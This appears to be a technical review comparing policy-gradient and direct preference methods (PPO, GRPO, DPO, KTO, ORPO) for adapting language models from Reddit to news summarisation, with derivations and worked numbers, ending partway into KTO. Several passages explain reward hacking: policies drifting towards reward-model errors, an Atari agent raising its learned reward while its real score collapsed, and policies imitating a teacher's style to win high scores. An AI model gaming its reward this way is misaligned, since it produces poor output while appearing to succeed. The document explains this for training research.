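# Policy-Gradient and Direct Preference Methods for Adapting Language Models: PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO Compared

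## Adapting a language model to a new dataset and measuring the result

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) after another. Preference training is a late stage in making such a model. It starts from judgements about responses. Typically, a person or another model has compared two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones.

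Two families of methods adapt a language model to a new dataset. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample new responses from the model during training, score them, and raise the probability of those that score well. Direct preference methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), train on stored judgements of responses with a supervised loss and need no separate scoring model.

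Collecting judgements costs money, and they always concern a particular kind of text. A team may have tens of thousands of judgements about one kind and none about the kind its users will submit. The choice between policy-gradient and direct preference methods then depends on how well what a model learns from one dataset transfers to another.

### Labels from Reddit, articles from the news

Suppose a team wants a model that summarises news articles, but its preference labels all concern summaries of Reddit posts. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sets up this case with two public datasets. The source dataset, which supplies the preference labels, is Reddit TL;DR, with about 92,000 pairs of summaries, each labelled with a human preference. The target dataset, on which the adapted model must work, is CNN/DailyMail,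 with about 287,000 news articles and no preference labels. The Reddit posts are informal and average 310 tokens, while the news articles are formal and average 760.

Each news article in the target dataset comes with a human-written summary, but the dataset has no labels indicating which of two summaries is better. Much of the practical problem is deciding where to use the unlabelled material.

A dataset that is new to preference training may resemble text from pretraining, so the model may already have learned its style and subject matter well. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which usually includes news. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, pretraining had included news articles, while all the human data and all the reinforcement learning came from Reddit.

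The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. SFT needs only prompts and good answers, so the team can use Reddit posts with their summaries, news articles with theirs, or a mixture. Preference training follows and requires comparisons between responses. The team can use the Reddit pairs or create pairs for the news articles by pseudo-labelling. Karouzos and colleagues have a larger "teacher" model summarise each article, then label its summary as better and the dataset's human-written summary as worse. No person compares the two, so the labels depend on the assumption that the teacher's summaries are better than the dataset's.

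Their main combinations, applied to the running example, are these:

| Setting | Data for SFT | Data for preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | Reddit | Reddit pairs |
| Direct alignment | none | Reddit pairs |
| Mixed SFT | Reddit and news | Reddit pairs |
| Target SFT | news | Reddit pairs |
| Pseudo-labelled | teacher's news summaries | synthetic news pairs |

Training methods can be compared fairly only within a row. If one method starts from a model trained with SFT on mixed data and another from a model trained with SFT on Reddit data alone, any difference in their results on news may come from the data rather than the method.

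Policy-gradient methods can use the new dataset at one more stage, reinforcement learning, because they need only prompts and a way to score responses. A team could give the model news articles during this stage and score its summaries with a scorer trained on Reddit. A direct preference method cannot use an article that has no labelled response. The drawback is that the scorer then works on text outside its training data. When Karouzos and colleagues run reinforcement learning on news prompts in the pseudo-labelled setting, they train the scorer on the synthetic news pairs.

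### Policies, rewards and divergence

The policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the model being trained. It gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT model. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$.

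A reward model gives any response a score, $r(x,y)$. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, developers often build one by removing the output layer of a pretrained language model and adding a layer that returns a single number. They then fit it to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

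$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example that illustrates both the formula and how much it assumes. Suppose judges prefer summary A to B with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.7. Then A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, and B's exceeds C's by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. A's reward therefore exceeds C's by about 1.253, so under the model judges must prefer A to C with probability σ(1.253) ≈ 0.778. But real judges might prefer A to C only half the time, if they notice different qualities in different pairs, and then no assignment of rewards would fit all three probabilities.

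Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to maximize the probability of the observed verdicts. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change them either, because each pair compares two responses to the same prompt. A news summary and a Reddit summary that both score 3 may therefore differ in quality.

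A policy that chases reward without restraint tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. The usual remedy is to charge it for moving away from the reference policy. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probability 0.5 each. A policy at 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and one that always gives the first response has 0.69. Now let the reference policy give 0.99 and 0.01. A policy at 0.5 each has a divergence of about 1.61. Dropping a common response is thus fairly cheap, while promoting one that the reference policy almost never produced costs a good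 deal more.

Training with the penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price of divergence.

The source of the responses is a separate choice. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, while online training samples new ones from the current policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the coverage of the fixed dataset limits what offline training can learn efficiently. In that paper's online scheme, each round also collects new preference data and updates the reward model. PPO and GRPO, in the form considered here, sample new responses but keep the reward model fixed after training it on the old labels. The policy can therefore produce summaries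 that no Reddit annotator saw, and the reward model still scores them by extrapolating from what those annotators liked.

### Win rate and the generalisation gap

To measure quality, an evaluator takes $N$ test prompts from a dataset $D$, samples a response $y_i$ from the policy for each, and asks a judge to compare it with a comparison response $c_i$:

$$W_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } c_i\big].$$

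The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, so $W_D$ is the share of prompts for which it holds. In the running example, $c_i$ is the summary that came with the post or article. The judge is now usually another language model, and its agreement with people needs to be checked separately.

Zhang and Ranganath give a reason for making win rate the central measure. They set two requirements for any score for a policy. For a single prompt with one response on each side, the score should rise with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response. It should also weight prompts, responses and comparison responses by how often each occurs. They prove that only a win rate meets both requirements, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities. The share of stored pairs that a model ranks correctly, a popular alternative, fails the second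 requirement because the policy might hardly ever produce either response in a stored pair.

The win rate always depends on the comparison responses, however. Sixty per cent against careless summaries and sixty per cent against excellent ones describe different models. This matters as soon as anyone compares win rates across datasets, which is what the generalisation gap does:

$$G = W_{\text{source}} - W_{\text{target}}.$$

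*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to measure generalisation, with a smaller gap meaning that performance drops less on unfamiliar data. But the two win rates are measured against different reference summaries, one set written by Reddit users and the other by journalists. If the Reddit summaries are worse than the news ones, a policy that summarises both kinds of text equally well will show a positive gap, and if they are better, the gap will be negative. Comparing several methods' gaps on the same two datasets is safer than interpreting one gap alone, because all the methods are compared with the same reference summaries.

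Even then a small gap can mislead. Here are three invented models, with win rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Reddit (source) | News (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| B | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| C | 90 | 65 | 25 |

A and B have the same gap, but A summarises well on both the source dataset and the news, while B loses most comparisons on both and so has little room to fall. C has by far the largest gap, yet its win rate on news is 24 points higher than B's. A team that needs news summaries should therefore pick A first and C second, a ranking that can't be worked out from the gap alone. The gap is useful for judging transfer only when reported with the target win rate. Any change in the gap also needs to be traced to its cause, because the gap shrinks whether the target score rises or the source score falls.

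### Output diversity

Win rate doesn't measure how much a policy's responses to the same prompt differ. Kirk and colleagues measure this by sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues use the same method. Both sample at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens and reduces the variety in the samples. Karouzos and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7 when they measure win rates, so their win rates and diversity scores describe somewhat different output from the same model.

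With $O_i$ for the set of responses to prompt $i$, and $d$ for any measure of the diversity of a set, the per-prompt diversity is the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(O_i).$$

Three choices of $d$ recur. One counts word sequences. The older distinct score divides the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ words) in a set by the total number, and it penalises length, because a longer text inevitably repeats more words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the denominator with the number of different words one would expect from random drawing. For $U$ different words among $C$ in total, and a vocabulary of $V$ words, the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is

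$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

For example, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, drawing 1,000 words at random yields about 632 different ones, and drawing 2,000 yields about 865. A set with 316 different words in 1,000 and a set with 432 in 2,000 therefore both get an EAD of 0.50, whereas the plain score falls from 0.32 to 0.22. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets values near 0 as heavy repetition and values near 1 as a varied vocabulary for the length. For longer n-grams, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) pools all responses to a prompt and replaces $V$ with $V^n$, the number of possible sequences. Kirk and colleagues average over $n$ from 1 to 5.

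The adjustment has little effect at realistic sizes. Sixteen summaries of 40 words contain 640 words. Drawing that many at random from the 30,522-entry vocabulary that Liu and colleagues use in their demonstration would give about 633 different words, so the adjusted and plain scores differ by about one per cent. The difference is even smaller with $V^n$ in place of $V$. A method can therefore still lower its EAD just by making summaries longer.

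For meaning, evaluators use a sentence-embedding model, which maps each response to a vector $e_j$ so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For $K$ responses, semantic diversity is one minus the mean over all pairs:

$$1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(e_j, e_k).$$

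Two replies can give the same answer in almost entirely different words, as in a test case reproduced in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022): "Sorry, but I don't agree" and "I think you are wrong about that".

Their own measure looks at logic. A natural language inference model takes two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst add 1 for each contradiction, subtract 1 for each entailment and ignore the rest, so a set with two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment scores 1. Karouzos and colleagues use the model's probabilities instead, averaged over pairs of sentences $(a,b)$ from the responses:

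$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\big[p_{\text{entail}}(a,b) - p_{\text{contradict}}(a,b)\big].$$

This score ranges from 0 to 2, and values above 1 mean that contradiction outweighs entailment. Whether a high score is desirable depends on the task. Two opposite replies in a chat may both be good, but if two summaries of one article contradict each other, at least one misrepresents the article.

All three measures assess diversity among responses to a single prompt. Mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few near-identical responses or templates, can also occur across prompts, as when every summary opens with the same phrase regardless of the article. Kirk and colleagues therefore also take one response from each prompt and measure the diversity of that set.

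### The question for the evidence

Which family of methods, given the same Reddit labels and the same unlabelled news, produces a model that wins more comparisons on the news, keeps its responses varied, and does so reliably? Reliability here means training stability, which is when few runs fail and the result depends little on the random seed, the settings and model size. A description of how the five methods work comes first, followed by theory, direct comparisons on the tasks the models were trained for, benchmarks with many training runs, transfer experiments, measurements of diversity and model developers' published recipes.

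## How PPO and GRPO train a model on its own outputs

PPO and GRPO share the objective given above, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used this objective to train language models. The two methods differ mainly in how they determine whether a response was better than the policy's usual output.

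### From expected reward to an update

Leave the KL penalty aside for a moment. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum, over every possible response, of its probability times its reward. There are far too many possible summaries of an article to compute that sum, so training has to estimate from a few samples how the sum would change if the model's parameters $\theta$ changed slightly. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, because the reward of a given response is a fixed number. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the gradient is

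$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling can approximate it. The algorithm samples a response, finds the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. The update uses the reward only as a number, so the scorer can be a neural network, a short program or a person.

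This basic update is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the policy chooses between two summaries with probability 0.5 each, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first summary and −0.5 for the second. If their rewards are 11 and 10, a single sample gives an update of either 5.5 or −5. The average is 0.25, the correct value, but it takes about 440 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.25. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards makes the update 0.25 for either summary (0.5 × 0.5 or −0.5 × −0.5), so every sample gives the correct value.

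The number subtracted is a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. A baseline $b$ leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled response, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Learned rewards badly need a baseline because their overall level is arbitrary. PPO estimates the baseline with a second neural network, and GRPO calculates it from the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

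### PPO step by step

**The reward model.** The team first fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which amounts to minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the better response two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The team then freezes the reward model.

**Sampling and scoring.** In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of every token it chose. Call the policy at this moment $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the usual way of spreading reward over tokens. The last token receives the reward model's score, and every token pays a charge of

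$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.035 for a token to which the policy gives probability 0.4 and the reference policy gives 0.2. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward. The per-token penalties summed over a whole response, averaged over the policy's samples, equal the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, added this per-token penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

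Given an unfinished response, the value network predicts the reward still to come. It is usually about as large as the policy, and teams often initialize it with the reward model's weights. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

Write $V_t$ for the prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for that token's reward. The change in outlook that the token brings is

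$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

with $V = 0$ after the last token. PPO usually combines these changes by generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a summary has only three tokens, the value network's predictions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the final score is 1, and there is no KL penalty. The changes are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.8. If $\lambda = 0$, these are also the advantages, and the second token's is negative because the prediction fell after it. If $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and the second token's is positive because the final score was higher than the prediction of 0.6. A low $\lambda$ relies more on the value network, which may be wrong, and a high one relies more on the final score, which varies a lot from sample to sample. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human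 Feedback*, gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, which in this example produces advantages of about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.80.

**The probability ratio and clipping.** Sampling is slow, so it is tempting to make several updates with one batch. After the first update, though, the samples come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

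which starts at 1 and moves as training changes the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated updates on the same samples often change the policy destructively. Their remedy was to maximise the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. They suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

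Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.10. The table shows the objective for that token at several new probabilities.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | pushed up |
| +2 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no push |
| −2 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no push |
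| −2 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | pushed down |

In the second row, the token's probability has already risen past 0.12, so raising it further gains nothing. The last row shows why the formula takes a minimum. The token was a bad choice but has become more likely anyway, perhaps because of updates meant for other tokens, and the minimum lets PPO still correct it. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further, but updates for other tokens can still push it outside the clipping range.

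Clipping compares the policy with its own version from the start of the round, so the permitted range moves with the policy, and many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty restrains this cumulative change because it always compares the policy with the same reference policy.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best version that penalised divergence from the old policy. These were tiny networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model starts from a policy that already writes well. Lambert notes that language-model teams often make only one update per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and most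 of the restraint on the policy comes from the KL penalty.

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. It trains the policy and the value network and only runs the other two. It doesn't need a separate copy of the old policy, because the program has stored the probabilities that policy gave. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. The InstructGPT team used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network.

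### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to drop the value network, which uses a lot of memory and computation. The network is also hard to train well because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, scores them all, and standardises the scores within the group:

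$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$, so it can't credit a good opening sentence separately from a bad ending. PPO's value network makes that separation possible in principle.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of one article, with rewards 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. Their squares average 0.125, so the standard deviation is about 0.354. Dividing the deviations by it gives advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The update makes the first summary more likely and the third less likely. The other two contribute nothing to the reward part of the update, although they helped set the baseline. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three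 instead of four changes the advantages of ±1.41 to ±1.22.

If all four rewards are equal, every deviation is zero and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is zero. The policy then gets no signal about which response is better, and only the KL term still affects it.

GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a difference of a hundredth of a point can produce the same advantages as a difference of half a point. With rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50, the deviations are fifty times smaller than in the previous example, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are again about 1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0. In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse −1 whatever the margin, which hints at a formal connection between GRPO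 and DPO. Dividing by the standard deviation also causes some of GRPO's known failure modes.

A baseline mustn't depend on the response it is used to evaluate, but the group mean does, because it includes that response's own reward. Lambert shows algebraically that this does little harm. Before division by the standard deviation, subtracting the mean of all $G$ rewards gives $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage obtained by subtracting the mean of the other responses' rewards. With four responses, each advantage is a quarter smaller.

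The rest follows PPO, with the same ratio and the same clipping. GRPO averages the clipped term over the tokens of each response and then over the group. It applies the KL penalty directly in the loss rather than subtracting it from the reward, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as

$$u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

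GRPO's KL penalty is zero when the trained and reference policies agree and is never negative, whereas PPO's can be negative on individual tokens. The main run in DeepSeekMath used 64 sampled responses per question, a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04 and one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

GRPO thus saves the memory a value network would use but requires more sampling, and larger groups bring diminishing returns. In *SALT*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this to the advantages in a group summing to zero, which cancels whatever the responses' gradients have in common and leaves the policy to learn only from their differences. When they raised the group size from 2 to 256 on reasoning tasks, their measures of independent signal levelled off. By the same logic, GRPO gets very little signal from a policy whose summaries of an article have become nearly identical.

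### Learned rewards and correctness checks

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs generated code against tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the problem is to find the sum of the primes below 20, a response with the final answer 77 scores 1 regardless of its reasoning. PPO and GRPO can use either kind of score, and the original GRPO experiments used a learned reward model even for mathematics.

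Binary scores make tied groups common. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, there is a 66% chance that four attempts all succeed or all fail. With 64 attempts the chance falls to about 0.1%, which is a good reason to use large groups. A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, but it gives near ties, and GRPO magnifies the small differences between those scores.

For transfer, the more important difference is that a correctness check doesn't have to extrapolate. A test of whether an answer equals 77 is as reliable on new problems as on old ones, as long as someone supplies the right answers. No such program can determine which of two news summaries a reader would prefer. Success with GRPO on unfamiliar mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that it will transfer preferences from Reddit to the news, because changing the mathematics problems didn't make the scorer less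 reliable.

### What the new dataset contributes

In the running example, the team can introduce news data into PPO or GRPO through the prompts, the starting checkpoint or the reward model. With news prompts, the policy trains on the kind of text it will receive in use, whereas with Reddit prompts, what it learns has to transfer to news.

Training starts from the SFT checkpoint, and the usual set-up also freezes a copy of that checkpoint as the reference policy. The KL penalty therefore discourages the policy from leaving the style it learned in SFT. That style would be news if SFT used news summaries, but if SFT used only Reddit summaries, the penalty discourages any move away from Reddit style, including changes that would suit news articles.

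*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a change in the data is more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair the policy if the reward model still works. In an example from Atari games, the researchers froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose, but its actual game score plummeted.

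That experiment changed only the agent, whereas a new dataset also changes the prompts. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that reward models become less accurate on both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses, and that unfamiliar responses reduce accuracy more. If that holds for summaries, SFT on the news dataset would make the reward model less accurate, because it teaches the policy to write like a journalist and so to produce responses unlike any that the Reddit-trained reward model learned from.

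If the reward model scores every summary of an article two points too high, GRPO removes the error completely by subtracting the group mean. PPO's value network has to learn to predict the error, and until it does, all summaries of that article get too much credit. The harmful errors are those that differ between summaries of the same article. Take the four summaries from before, with true rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and suppose the reward model overrates the third by 1.5 points because it is chatty in a way that Reddit annotators liked. The scores become 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the advantages become about 0.30, −0.90, 1.51 and −0.90, so the third summary gets the strongest push upwards even though it is the worst.

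Such errors don't average out over training, because the policy drifts towards them. A larger $\beta$ slows the drift but also limits useful adaptation.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses addresses the cause. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did this periodically with new human labels. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on fresh samples, mixes in 10% of the older data, and resets the reference policy to the current policy each time. But retraining needs new judgements, which a team with no labels for news summaries doesn't have. The team can use pseudo-labels instead, as in the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, but these introduce a different error. Since the teacher's summary always counts as the better one, a reward model can fit the synthetic pairs perfectly just by recognising the teacher's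 style. A policy trained against that reward model can then get high scores by imitating the style, even if its summaries are poor.

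## How DPO, KTO and ORPO train a model on stored preferences

In their usual form, DPO, KTO and ORPO compute a loss from the probabilities that the policy gives to stored responses, without sampling and scoring new ones. DPO is the most closely related to PPO and GRPO because its loss is derived from the same objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty.

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

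Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss in four steps. The first finds the best possible policy for a given reward function $r$. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and changing its sign turns the task into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big], \qquad q(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

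This average would be a KL divergence if $q$ summed to one over all responses. Call its actual sum $Z(x)$. Dividing $q$ by $Z(x)$ produces a true KL divergence and leaves over a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

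Suppose a prompt has two possible summaries, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential factors are about 7.39 and 1, and the best policy gives the summaries probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is about 22,000 and the second summary's probability is close to zero. A real prompt has too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$, so this formula can't be used by itself to train a model.

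The second step solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the first term is 0.28 for one summary and −0.72 for the other. Adding $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 0.72, recovers the rewards 1 and 0.

Third, this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ and only their difference counts, so the term that nobody could compute cancels. The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and chooses its parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Let $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which is positive when the policy makes the response more likely than the reference policy does. The loss for one pair is

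$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_w) - \beta\,\ell(y_l)\big).$$

This is the loss used to train PPO's reward model, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio replacing the reward model's score. That quantity is the policy's implied reward, so a DPO policy is also a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality, because adding a suitable constant for each prompt puts any reward function into this form without changing the Bradley–Terry probabilities or the best policy. DPO and PPO therefore have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but they may reach different policies after training on a finite set of Reddit pairs.

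### What a DPO update does

Write $\hat r(y)$ for the implied reward of a response. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implied rewards rank the rejected response higher.

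In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and a Reddit post has two stored summaries. After training, the preferred summary has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy. The other summary has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as likely as under the reference policy. The margin is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$, the policy's implied probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is about 0.47. The table also shows three other states of the same pair.

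| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, other | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical. By the last row, the pair has almost no further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found this decline important because the model could degenerate when trained without the weight.

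The weight also depends on $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets each pair move the policy further before its weight becomes small. For the weight to drop to 0.05, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach about 29 with $\beta = 0.1$, but only about 6 with $\beta = 0.5$.

The DPO loss measures each response's probability relative to the reference policy, so a trained model can still assign the rejected response a higher probability. If the reference makes the preferred response a thousand times less likely than the rejected one, a gap of 5 in the log-ratios multiplies its relative probability by 148, which still leaves it nearly seven times less likely. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) measured average log-probability per token and found that DPO-trained models gave the preferred response the higher value in only about half of their training pairs. The loss can also fall while both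 responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling the responses in the stored pairs from the reference policy itself, but in practice teams reuse public datasets. The Reddit pairs, for instance, contain samples from an SFT model similar to, but not the same as, the one they trained. When the original SFT model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the text in the pairs.

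For each pair, the program computes the log-probabilities of two responses under two models, which takes four forward passes. In *Lecture 6* of a course on preference training, Lambert advises computing the reference policy's log-probabilities once and storing them, since that policy never changes. This cuts peak memory by about half.

### KTO: single responses with a good or bad label

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for training on thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels of single responses, which are cheaper to collect and more plentiful than comparisons of two responses.

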